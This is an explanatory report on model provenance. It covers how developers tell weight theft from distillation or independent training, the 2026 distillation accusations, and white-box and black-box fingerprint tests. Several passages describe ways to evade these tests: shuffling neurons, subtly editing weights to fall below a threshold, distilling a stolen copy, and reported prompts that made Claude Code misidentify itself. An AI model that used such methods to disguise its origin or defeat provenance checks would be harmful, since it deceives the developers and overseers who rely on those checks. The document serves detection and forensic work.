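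A rival with a leaked recipe has the developer's method but must still train its own model. That model may have the same unusual architecture or be strong at the same tasks. Its weights will differ because training starts from different random numbers, and there is no reason to expect it to identify itself by the developer's name. RAND's study of leaked recipes, published in July 2026, identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such know-how. Participating experts rated human spying, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible routes for all five tiers of attacker. This explanation is therefore worth taking seriously even if the rival has no state backing. RAND also notes that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. A thief could apply those methods to a new model, which would then look like the product of a leaked recipe.

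Convergent training happens because developers read the same papers, collect much of the same public text and aim for high scores on the same tests. They also build openly on one another's work. According to Asia Times, the American company Thinking Machines Lab largely modelled the architecture of its Inkling model on China's DeepSeek-V3, and in the later stages of training used data generated by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding startup Cursor has said it built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. Two companies that start from the same published model will end up with related models, although neither took anything from the other. Some convergence is accidental, because web pages now contain many answers written by AI, and a developer that collects web text can pick up a competitor's phrases without using the competitor's service.

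A rival can also combine these methods. A thief could query a stolen copy on its own machines and train a different-looking model on the answers. The new model would be distilled, but the developer would find no suspicious accounts because the thief never used the developer's service.

### What the signs suggest

The ratings in this table are judgements based on how each process works, not on measured frequencies. They apply to a rival that has not tried to disguise its model.

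| Sign | Copied weights | Distillation | Leaked recipe | Convergent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself by the original's name | Likely | Fairly likely | Unlikely | Unlikely, but possible through web text |
| Shares the original's style | Very likely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| Shares its rare errors | Very likely | Possible | Unlikely, unless the training data leaked too | Unlikely |
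| Same tokenizer | Very likely | Unlikely if the tokenizer is secret | Possible | Unlikely if it is secret, common if it is public |
| Same architecture | Very likely | Unlikely if the design is secret | Likely | Possible, especially with a published design |
| Near-identical output probabilities on varied text | Very likely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Sudden jump in ability | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possible |

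Near-identical output probabilities best distinguish copied weights from distillation or independent development. A shared architecture or tokenizer suggests copying only if the developer kept those details secret, and even then the rival could have learned them from a leak that didn't include the weights.

A sudden jump in ability is poor evidence of theft. RAND cites an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company that adopted two years of other people's methods at once would gain as much as it would from eight times the computing power. It could learn those methods from published papers or a leak.

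### How to weigh a sign

A likelihood ratio measures how well a sign separates two explanations. It is the probability of seeing the sign if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the second is true. A ratio of 20 means the sign is twenty times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. If the ratio is 1, the sign doesn't help you choose between them.

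Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of stolen copies of Claude would say they are Claude, as would 60% of models distilled from Claude and 3% of models developed independently. If a rival's model says it is Claude, the likelihood ratio between distillation and independent development is 60% divided by 3%, or 20, so this claim is strong evidence against independent development. The ratio between theft and distillation is 1, so the claim doesn't help the developer distinguish between them.

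To get from these ratios to a probability of theft, the developer also has to estimate how likely each explanation was before it saw the sign. It then multiplies each estimate by the chance of the sign under that explanation, and divides by the total of the products. With invented starting estimates, the calculation looks like this:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of the sign | Product | Probability after |
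|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | 1% | 60% | 0.60% | 2.9% |
| Distillation | 30% | 60% | 18.00% | 87.1% |
| Leaked recipe | 4% | 3% | 0.12% | 0.6% |
| Convergent training | 65% | 3% | 1.95% | 9.4% |

The probability of theft nearly triples, but only because independent development is now much less likely. Distillation is still thirty times as likely as theft.

Other evidence could make theft the more likely explanation. Suppose the developer then finds that the two models' output probabilities nearly match on varied text, and that such a match has a 50% chance under theft (the thief may have trained the copy further), a 0.5% chance under distillation and almost no chance otherwise. The match is 100 times as likely under theft as under distillation, so the probability of theft rises from 2.9% to about 77%.

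Combining signs this way works only if each is separate evidence. If a rival trained on Claude's answers, the name, the style and a few favourite phrases may all come from the same transcripts, and a developer that counts them as three findings will overstate its case. A thief can also easily remove the name, so a rival model that never calls itself Claude is only slightly less likely to be a stolen copy.

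### Shared errors and inherited traits

Independently built models make many of the same mistakes, so shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying than they seem, even though there are more ways to be wrong than right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

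A developer therefore needs to know how rare an error is among unrelated models. Suppose a stolen copy would repeat an error 95% of the time. If 60% of unrelated models make the same error, a stolen copy is only about 1.6 times as likely to show it as an independently built model. If one unrelated model in a thousand makes it, a stolen copy is 950 times as likely to show it. Even a rare error could come from distillation, because the rival may have trained on an answer that contained it. The most useful errors for identifying theft are rare ones on subjects a distiller would have had no reason to ask about.

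Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody can see in the answers. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. The effect did not appear when the two models had been trained from different base models.

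That condition could help an investigator. A rival model built on a different base model can learn a visible habit from Claude's answers, but on this evidence it should not pick up a hidden one. If it did show a trait that wasn't visible in its training data, its starting weights might be related to the developer's. But the developer seldom knows what data the rival used, so it can't easily show that the trait was absent.

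### Why distillation is now the usual suspicion

In the example above, distillation had a much higher starting probability than theft. Accusations made in 2026 support that ordering, although they don't establish exact percentages. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). In a letter dated 10 June and seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

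In September Anthropic published a much larger figure for Alibaba, over 151 million exchanges from May to July. The two periods overlap, so the counts should not be added together. Anthropic gave figures for four other companies as well, over periods of different lengths:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
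| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Anthropic got these figures by studying the accounts and requests on its own service and working out who was behind them, not by comparing models. The attributions are one company's claims about its competitors. Distillation through a developer's service leaves records of accounts and requests, so a developer is much better placed to notice it than theft of the weights, which leaves no such records.

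According to the same investigation, rivals obtained Claude's private reasoning without having its weights, so similar reasoning in a rival's model no longer helps to tell theft from distillation. Claude hides its raw reasoning from users and returns only a coded reference to it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and induced Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning, which they could then train on.

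Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made their own accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (units of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They consider distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development work and believe the Chinese government is probably aware of it.

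Some of the details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot, published the same month, mentions Opus models and not Fable. The agencies may have had other sources, and neither problem gives much reason to doubt that large distillation campaigns took place. But both are reasons not to rely on the advisory for exactly which models were used to train which.

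### The dispute over Kimi K3

The claim about Fable had first become public in July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on 22 July that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He said the company had built an internal platform for switching between access methods to avoid detection, according to Asia Times. He called such campaigns "stealing", and another US official called this one a "heist". Both meant the use of Claude's answers, and neither alleged that Moonshot had copied Fable's weights.

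Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US was finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He could have meant patterns that developers had hidden in their models' answers, or just telltale phrases. A rival can pick up either through distillation, so his remark isn't evidence of stolen weights. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious and thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT systems.

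Moonshot denied the accusation. Its business head, Huang Zhenxin, credited K3's performance to three of the company's own innovations, including changes to the architecture. A large difference between K3's architecture and Fable's would be good evidence that K3 is not a modified copy of Fable, but weak evidence against distillation, since a company can train a model with a new architecture on another model's answers.

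Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in "JUST 15 DAYS". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply and objections from outside experts, who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

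Xian's argument is a reason to doubt that Moonshot built K3 on Fable's answers from the start. It is a less strong reason to doubt that Fable's answers improved K3, because a developer can add such data late in training, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi's answers. The window may also have been longer than he implied. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates a restriction on Fable 5 to 12 June, so the model existed nearly three weeks before 1 July, though it is unclear whether Moonshot had access to it then.

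The Chinese government rejected the charges too. On 27 July, its Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) that the accusations lacked "any actual evidence". The ministry pointed to the short interval between Chinese and American releases and added that many American companies distil Chinese models. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the American complaints a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, CNN reports.

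The companies have said less about the detailed allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters about the June letter. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek did not answer an inquiry made outside office hours, according to 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*. The same article reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat research at Anthropic, acknowledged to Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its own models. He objects to companies doing it without permission.

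### When the answers really do come from Claude

Anthropic says in the September report that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's, relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over one ten-day period. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for selected users of certain coding tools. If so, a customer who asked "Kimi" what model it was and was told "Claude" may have received a correct answer.

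A developer's own model can also be mistaken for a rival's. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, identify itself as a MiniMax product. The name a model gives can therefore reflect its training, its current instructions, or the fact that a different model is answering.

Relaying could also mislead a more careful tester. Someone who put thousands of questions to a rival's service might find rare errors and habits identical to Claude's and conclude that the rival had stolen the weights, when the service was passing the questions on to Claude. As 林 points out, the way to establish which model answers a service's questions is to look at the service's design and processing records, which outsiders rarely see.

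Testers can rule out a live connection to Claude when a model's weights are published. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, according to Just Security, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model on machines that can't reach Claude. Any resemblance that remains must come from the released files.

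## With the suspect model's files in hand, can a copy be proved?

A developer that has a rival model's weights can compare them with its own. Anthropic could do this with Kimi K3, because Moonshot has published the files. Researchers call this comparison a white-box test. It looks for a fingerprint, a property of the weights that can identify a copy or descendant even after its new owner has altered it. The best tests come close to proving that two models share an ancestor, but they can't show who copied the files or whether that person had permission.

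### Why separately trained models have unrelated weights

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons, small units that turn the layer's inputs into one number each. The weights of one neuron form one row of a matrix, or table of numbers. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the model's answers, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Which neuron ends up doing which job depends on the random numbers that training starts from. If two developers train the same design on the same data, neuron 1 in one model might resemble neuron 4,812 in the other, or none at all.

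Further training changes a neuron's weights but doesn't move the neuron, so the neurons of a retrained copy still line up with the original's. An examiner can check for this by pairing each neuron in one model with its closest counterpart in the other. Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, so chance would pair all ten with the neurons in their own positions only about once in 3.6 million tries.

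In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test that gives an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models had started from separate random numbers. They compared all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-values were below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for the descendants of Meta's Llama 2, including Llemma, which had received further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2 itself.

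To check whether similar training causes false alarms, they also trained two models on the same data by the same method, changing only the starting numbers and the order of the data. Four measures taken at four stages of training gave 16 results, the lowest of which was 0.027. A value that low is unsurprising among 16 results, and it is far above the values for related models.

The test also linked miqu, the model leaked by a Mistral customer's employee, to Llama 2 70B. Meta had published Llama 2's weights, so the link shows where miqu came from but is not evidence of theft. A match with a model whose developer never released the weights would be far more serious, because a rival would have no obvious legitimate way to get them.

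### What a disguise leaves unchanged

A thief can shuffle the neurons in one layer and adjust the next layer to fit. The model still gives the same answers, but the exact test and a simple number-by-number comparison both fail because the neurons have moved. Zhang, Liu and colleagues shuffled Llama 2's neurons this way in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026), and the number-by-number comparison gave a similarity of 0 between the model and its disguised copy.

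Other tests measure something that shuffling doesn't affect. A small example shows how this is possible. Matrix A has the rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Matrix B has the same rows in the opposite order, (−1, 1) and (2, 2), so no position holds the same number in both. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare lists of numbers, multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the products. The total is −2 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, so A and B look unrelated.

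But a matrix also turns one arrow into another, and A and B stretch arrows by the same amounts:

| Arrow | A turns it into | B turns it into | Stretched by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 2.83 times |
| (1, −1) | (0, −2) | (−2, 0) | 1.41 times |

These are the largest and smallest stretches either matrix can produce, called its singular values. Swapping the rows swaps the two coordinates of the result, which changes the arrow's direction but not its length.

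The same holds for a matrix of any size. The singular values of A are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales an arrow that stays on the same line.) Shuffling the rows of A gives PA, where P is a matrix such that PᵀP is the identity, the matrix that changes nothing. So (PA)ᵀ(PA) = AᵀPᵀPA = AᵀA, and the singular values stay the same. In the example, AᵀA has the rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) and the eigenvalues 8 and 2, whose square roots are 2.83 and 1.41.

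Singular values also change little when the weights change little. If further training changes one of the four numbers in A by 0.1, neither singular value can change by more than 0.1.

However, singular values leave out a lot of information. A matrix with the rows (2.83, 0) and (0, 1.41) has the same singular values as A, but reordering A's rows can't produce it. Unrelated models can therefore have similar singular values, and researchers have to find out how often that happens.

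### Three fingerprints based on singular values

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) examines a model's attention layers, which determine how much each earlier word affects the next one. Besides shuffling these layers, a thief can disguise them by doubling the numbers in one matrix and halving them in another, and the two changes cancel when the model runs. SELF first multiplies the two matrices together, so the changes cancel in the test too. It then takes the 256 largest singular values and 256 largest eigenvalues from each of the first eight layers and adds up the differences between the two models. A total below 24 counts as a match.

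On a benchmark of 65 models from seven families, SELF correctly judged whether two models were related 99.6% of the time. With a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 97.9% of the related ones. The 99.6% figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose its threshold, 24, partly for giving the best accuracy on that benchmark. But accuracy stayed above 99% for any threshold from 22 to 26, so the choice made little difference.

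The July 2026 method, in *Spectral Signatures*, measures how steeply the values in each matrix fall from largest to smallest, and compares how this changes from the first layer to the last. Zhang and colleagues used it to match 128 derived models to eight possible ancestors, and it chose correctly for 126 (98.44%). The method always picked one of the eight, so the result doesn't show how often it would wrongly match a model with no ancestor on the list. Such false matches are a worry because Meta's original LLaMA and its Llama 2, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.92 out of 1 against each other, while a model made by merging three others scored only 0.80 to 0.87 against its real parents. Zhu and colleagues' exact test found no link between the two Llamas.

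*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reduces a whole model to eight numbers that describe how evenly the singular values are spread at different depths. On a first set of 29 pairs of models, every related pair scored at least 0.91 and every unrelated pair at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the method caught 27 of 30 related pairs but also flagged 4 of 90 unrelated ones. The larger set is the better guide, and its errors show that a perfect score on a few dozen pairs can be misleading.

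These error rates matter a lot when theft seemed unlikely before the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival's model descends from its own. A match by the October method would raise that to about 17%, and a match by SELF, at the setting with 1% false alarms, to about 50%. A score far beyond the threshold would be stronger evidence. With a p-value as small as those for Llama 2's descendants, the starting estimate hardly matters, and the remaining doubt is whether the examiner made a mistake or the test's assumptions failed.

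### Matching neurons that have moved

Zhu and colleagues built a second test that works even if the thief shuffles the neurons. Many models have two matrices in each layer whose neurons must be in the same order, or the model stops working properly. The test finds the best pairing of neurons between the two models using the first matrix, then again using the second. If the models are related, the two pairings match, however thoroughly the neurons were shuffled. The result behaved like a p-value on 141 unrelated pairs of models, though it isn't exactly one, and it was close to zero for every related pair. The test still found the link after the researchers replaced the part of one layer that contains these matrices and retrained it from scratch. They tried this with each of the 32 layers in turn.

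*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) compares the activity of two models' neurons instead of their weights. It runs both models on the same ten passages and uses a technique from brain imaging to sort each model's neurons into 64 groups whose members tend to be active together. It then checks whether the activity of any group in one model rises and falls in step with that of a group in the other. A correlation above 0.5 counts as a match.

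Models from different makers scored between 0.17 and 0.38, but the paper gives scores only for selected pairs and reports no error rates. Some models from the same maker also matched. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against the older Qwen1.5-7B and 0.54 against the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. A match can therefore result from similar training data and methods, so the test is a poor way to distinguish copied weights from a leaked training recipe.

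### How much alteration the fingerprints survive

A new owner may have ordinary reasons to train a model further (fine-tuning), delete some of its weights or layers to save computing power (pruning), or store its weights less precisely (quantization). The table shows how well the methods worked after fine-tuning and pruning.

| Method | After further training | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| SELF (match below 24) | 12.7 for Llemma; 21.0 for a Qwen model retrained for programming | 2.8 to 23.3 |
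| July 2026 (scores up to 1) | 0.97 or more for variants of Llama 2 | 0.89 with half the weights removed; 0.40 with 70% removed |
| October 2026 (scores up to 1) | 0.97 or more | 1.00 with half the weights removed; 0.92 with 6 of 32 layers removed |
| Functional networks (match above 0.5) | 0.60 to 0.96 for variants of Llama 2 | 0.50 to 0.97 with half the model removed |
| Zhu and colleagues' second test | Near zero for all related pairs, as it should be | Identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B went into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B |

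Fine-tuning rarely hides a model's origin, even with hundreds of billions of tokens. Heavy pruning is more of a problem. SELF and the functional network test each had a case that barely passed, and the July method could no longer identify the model at 70% pruning. But pruning that heavily can damage the model, which gives a thief a reason to avoid it. Quantization has little effect where researchers have measured it. SELF's distance stayed below 0.02, and the October method's score stayed above 0.91.

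A thief who knows which test to expect can alter the model to evade it. He and colleagues made small changes to the weights that their own method depends on, and lowered the score to 0.89, which would fall just below a threshold of 0.9, while making the model only 3% worse at predicting text. SELF held up better: when its developers trained Llama 2 to escape detection, the distance stayed below 17 even after the model had become much worse.

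An accuser can also cheat if a test depends on the text that the examiner feeds into the models. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, searched for text that would make one such test give a false match, and raised the similarity between Llama 2 and an unrelated Qwen model from 28% to 95%. A court should therefore prefer a test that uses only the weights, or insist that both sides agree on the text in advance.

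### Two public disputes

In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University had published shortly before. Llama3-V's files worked with MiniCPM's code once the variables were renamed. Llama3-V could also read ancient characters from bamboo slips, an ability that MiniCPM's developers said came from material they had scanned and labelled themselves and never published. The students apologised and withdrew the model. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025) lists the case among earlier plagiarism disputes but wrongly credits MiniCPM to Moonshot.

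The admission makes this an easy case. A harder test of statistical fingerprints came in July 2025, when a group calling itself HonestAGI accused the Chinese technology company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so Huawei was accused of passing off Alibaba's work as its own, not of breaking in to steal it.

In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers are spread, for four attention matrices in every layer. This gave each model four curves running from its first layer to its last. They rescaled the curves and measured how well those of different models correlated. Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers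 concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, or turned an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its parts for each word. As a check, they showed that the curves had survived in a Qwen model that Alibaba was known to have upcycled.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Pangu's code. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* and zhangxinyue report Huawei's reply that it had reused open-source code and marked it properly. That is a reasonable explanation of the notice, since a company can reuse code without copying weights. A former employee also alleged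 that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025). HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but an archived copy remained, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

According to zhangxinyue, some commentators objected that standard deviations are not enough to show that one model came from another. The objection has good grounds. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number, and the rescaling removes the size of these numbers, leaving only the shape of their curve across the layers. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly whatever made them rise. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, not far below Pangu's score. Twelve models are also too few to show how often unrelated models would score above 0.9, and unlike Zhu and colleagues' work, the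 study gives no p-value for common descent.

The July 2026 study gives the accusation some support. Pangu scored 0.91 against Qwen2.5-14B but only 0.30 against the older Qwen1.5-14B and less than 0.1 against two models from other companies. But the study assumes Pangu was derived from Qwen, and 0.91 is slightly below its score for the two separately trained Llamas. Its method also summarises each layer in a few numbers and compares the pattern across layers, so it may have the same weaknesses as HonestAGI's method. Together, the findings justify suspicion but don't prove copying. Because Huawei published Pangu's weights, a test that matches individual neurons could provide much stronger evidence either way.

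### Hidden copies and distilled models

All these tests require the suspect model's files. If a company sells access to its model without publishing the weights, outsiders can only query the model, which calls for different tests. A court might order the company to give the files to a neutral examiner, who would also need the accuser's weights. A state that keeps a stolen model for its own use would not hand over the files.

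Distillation is hard to detect even with the files. Zhu and colleagues count a model as independent if it started from its own random numbers, even if it learned from another model's answers. SELF recognised three models that DeepSeek had produced by distillation, but it linked them to the Qwen and Llama models whose weights DeepSeek had started from, not to the DeepSeek model whose answers they had learned. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in their survey, *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, that fingerprints in the weights are typically weak after distillation.

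A thief could distill the stolen copy into a new model, trained from random starting weights, and publish only the new model. Its weights would be no closer to the original's than those of any other separately trained model. Finding no match between two models' weights can therefore be good evidence that a rival didn't release a modified copy, but it is much weaker evidence that the rival never had the original weights.

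## If the suspect model can only be questioned, what can be proved?

Most commercial models are available only through a website or a programming interface, so a developer that suspects one of them has to judge it by its answers. Researchers call this a black-box test. The best of these tests can establish almost beyond doubt that a rival's model has some connection with the developer's own. Showing that the weights were stolen is harder, because many of the tests could also give a positive result for a model distilled from the answers of the developer's model.

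The answers would also match if the rival's service secretly forwarded the questions to the developer's own model, as Anthropic says two companies did with Claude. A developer can check for this by seeing whether its test questions reach its own service when it sends them to the rival's.

### Planted questions

Before releasing a model, its developer can train it to give a particular answer to a question that nobody else is likely to ask. If a rival's model later gives the same answer, it probably descends from the developer's weights. An early method, from *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), used random strings as both question and answer. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes another method, which trains the model to give unexpected replies to 1,024 ordinary questions, such as "Deutsch" when asked for the official language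 of Germany.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) describes a version of its test with ten questions, in which two correct answers count as a match. The developer picks each answer from a list of 256. If an unrelated model had a 1 in 256 chance of getting each answer right, it would get two or more right in about one in 1,500 tests. A model that gives each planted answer 90% of the time would fail about one in 100 million tests.

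Planted questions are the best black-box way to tell copied weights from distillation. A distilled model is unlikely to give the planted answer if its maker never asked the original model that question. Liu and colleagues' survey of identification methods lists distillation among the changes that can weaken such marks. A match is therefore strong evidence of copied weights, as long as the planted answers haven't leaked. If the developer planted a different answer in each stored copy, a match could also show which copy the thief took.

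But the mark may not last. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) marked three models with Chain & Hash and then trained them further on public datasets. Afterwards, none of the planted questions worked on the two Llama models, and at most 10% worked on the Qwen model.

The researchers' own method, KinGuard, plants knowledge in a model instead of fixed answers. They wrote more than 300 short texts about six invented people in two families and trained the models on them. To test a suspect model, the examiner gives it the first half of each text and measures how many words its continuation shares with the real second half, then does the same with ordinary texts that weren't planted. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text gets a closer continuation than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so a model that wasn't trained on the planted texts should score around 50%.

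All three marked models scored 100% at first. Further training lowered most of the scores:

| Marked model | After Alpaca (52,000 examples) | After ShareGPT (6,000) | After Dolly (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 98% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 80% | 73% |

A Llama 2 model without the mark scored 55%, so the 62% in the table is weak evidence of the mark. Xu and colleagues compare these scores with the near-zero results of older methods. This makes KinGuard look better than it is, because its scale starts at about 50% and the older methods' scale starts at 0. Even so, most of the KinGuard marks clearly survived training that wiped out Chain & Hash.

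### Natural quirks

A developer that planted nothing can look for quirks the model already has. In one approach, a program adjusts a string of characters until the developer's model responds to it with a chosen answer, such as a secret number, while other models respond differently. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, called TRAP, on three ordinary language models. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated models, TRAP caught between 51% and 74% of the models derived from those three. On three reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, the search for suitable strings failed altogether. The strings exploit quirks of particular weights, so a distilled model with different starting weights would probably not respond to them, but this would need testing.

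Another approach is to give both models many ordinary prompts and count how often their answers agree. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a test with 3,000 prompts found 80% to 90% of derived models, and 90% to 95% of its matches were correct. Using more prompts found more derived models but also produced more false matches, because the test began to pick up models that were merely similar.

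*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two separately trained models can be more alike than a model and one derived from it. The paper compared two small Pythia models that the same research group had trained separately on nearly the same data. By one published measure, their similarity was 0.798, while the similarity between one of them and a model derived from it was only 0.771. The published test would have put the probability of two separately trained models being so alike by chance at about 1 in 100,000, so an accuser who relied on it would have wrongly concluded that one was derived from the other.

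General similarity also does not reliably distinguish theft from distillation. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeafBench, a collection of 149 models for comparing similarity tests, which includes distillation among the ways of deriving one model from another. A test that does well on it may be good at detecting both theft and distillation.

### Word probabilities

Some services reveal how probable the model considered each possible next word, which gives a tester much more information than the words alone. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes a mathematical constraint on these probabilities, a many-dimensional ellipse that differs from model to model. A distilled model would normally have its own ellipse, so a match would point to copied weights. But any change to the weights also changes the ellipse, so the test would miss a stolen copy that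 the thief had trained further. In October 2025, OpenAI was the only major provider that revealed these probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

Partial access to a suspect model's probabilities may not be enough to show where the model came from. Yang and colleagues tested an older method that compares those probabilities with the last layer of the developer's model. It identified 94% of the models derived from one original and 83% of those derived from another. When the method was limited to the 20 most probable words at each step, it did little better than guessing.

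Their own method works on services that reveal no probabilities, because the developer calculates them itself:

1. The tester puts 20 ordinary questions on mathematics, programming and reasoning to the suspect model and saves the answers.
2. The tester calculates how probable each word of those answers would have been under the developer's model, and under three unrelated public models.
3. A small neural network, which has learned to tell these four models apart, reduces the pattern of probabilities to a short list of numbers.
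4. The suspect counts as derived if its list is close to that of the developer's model and closer than to the other three.

The table gives the share of derived models that each kind of test caught when it wrongly flagged 3% of unrelated ones.

| Original model | Yang and colleagues' method | Best other black-box method | Best of three methods that use the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93% | 83% | 92% |
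| Qwen3-8B | 89% | 78% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 74% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 51% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 87% | 69% | 89% |

These are good results for 20 questions and about three minutes of computing, but they range from 54% to 100%, so a developer can't assume the method will work on its own model. The method also failed on a model made by merging a DeepSeek derivative with another model. The merged model scored lower than most of the unrelated ones.

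None of the suspect models in the study had been trained on the original model's answers. A distilled model, which is trained to imitate those answers, might well match the original too. Yang and colleagues recommend treating a match as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof".

### Traces of training order

Language models retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random, so the order is specific to each training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues use that order as a fingerprint. The developer measures how probable the suspect model finds passages from the developer's training data, then checks whether later passages tend to get higher probabilities. A model with no connection to the developer's training run cannot reflect that random order, even if it trained on exactly the same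 passages.

The effect is tiny, with correlations between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes it detectable. Multiplying the correlation by the square root of the number of passages gives roughly the number of standard deviations between the result and zero. If the correlation is 0.01, 10,000 passages give a result about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily happen by chance. A million passages give about ten, which would happen by chance less than once in 10²² tries.

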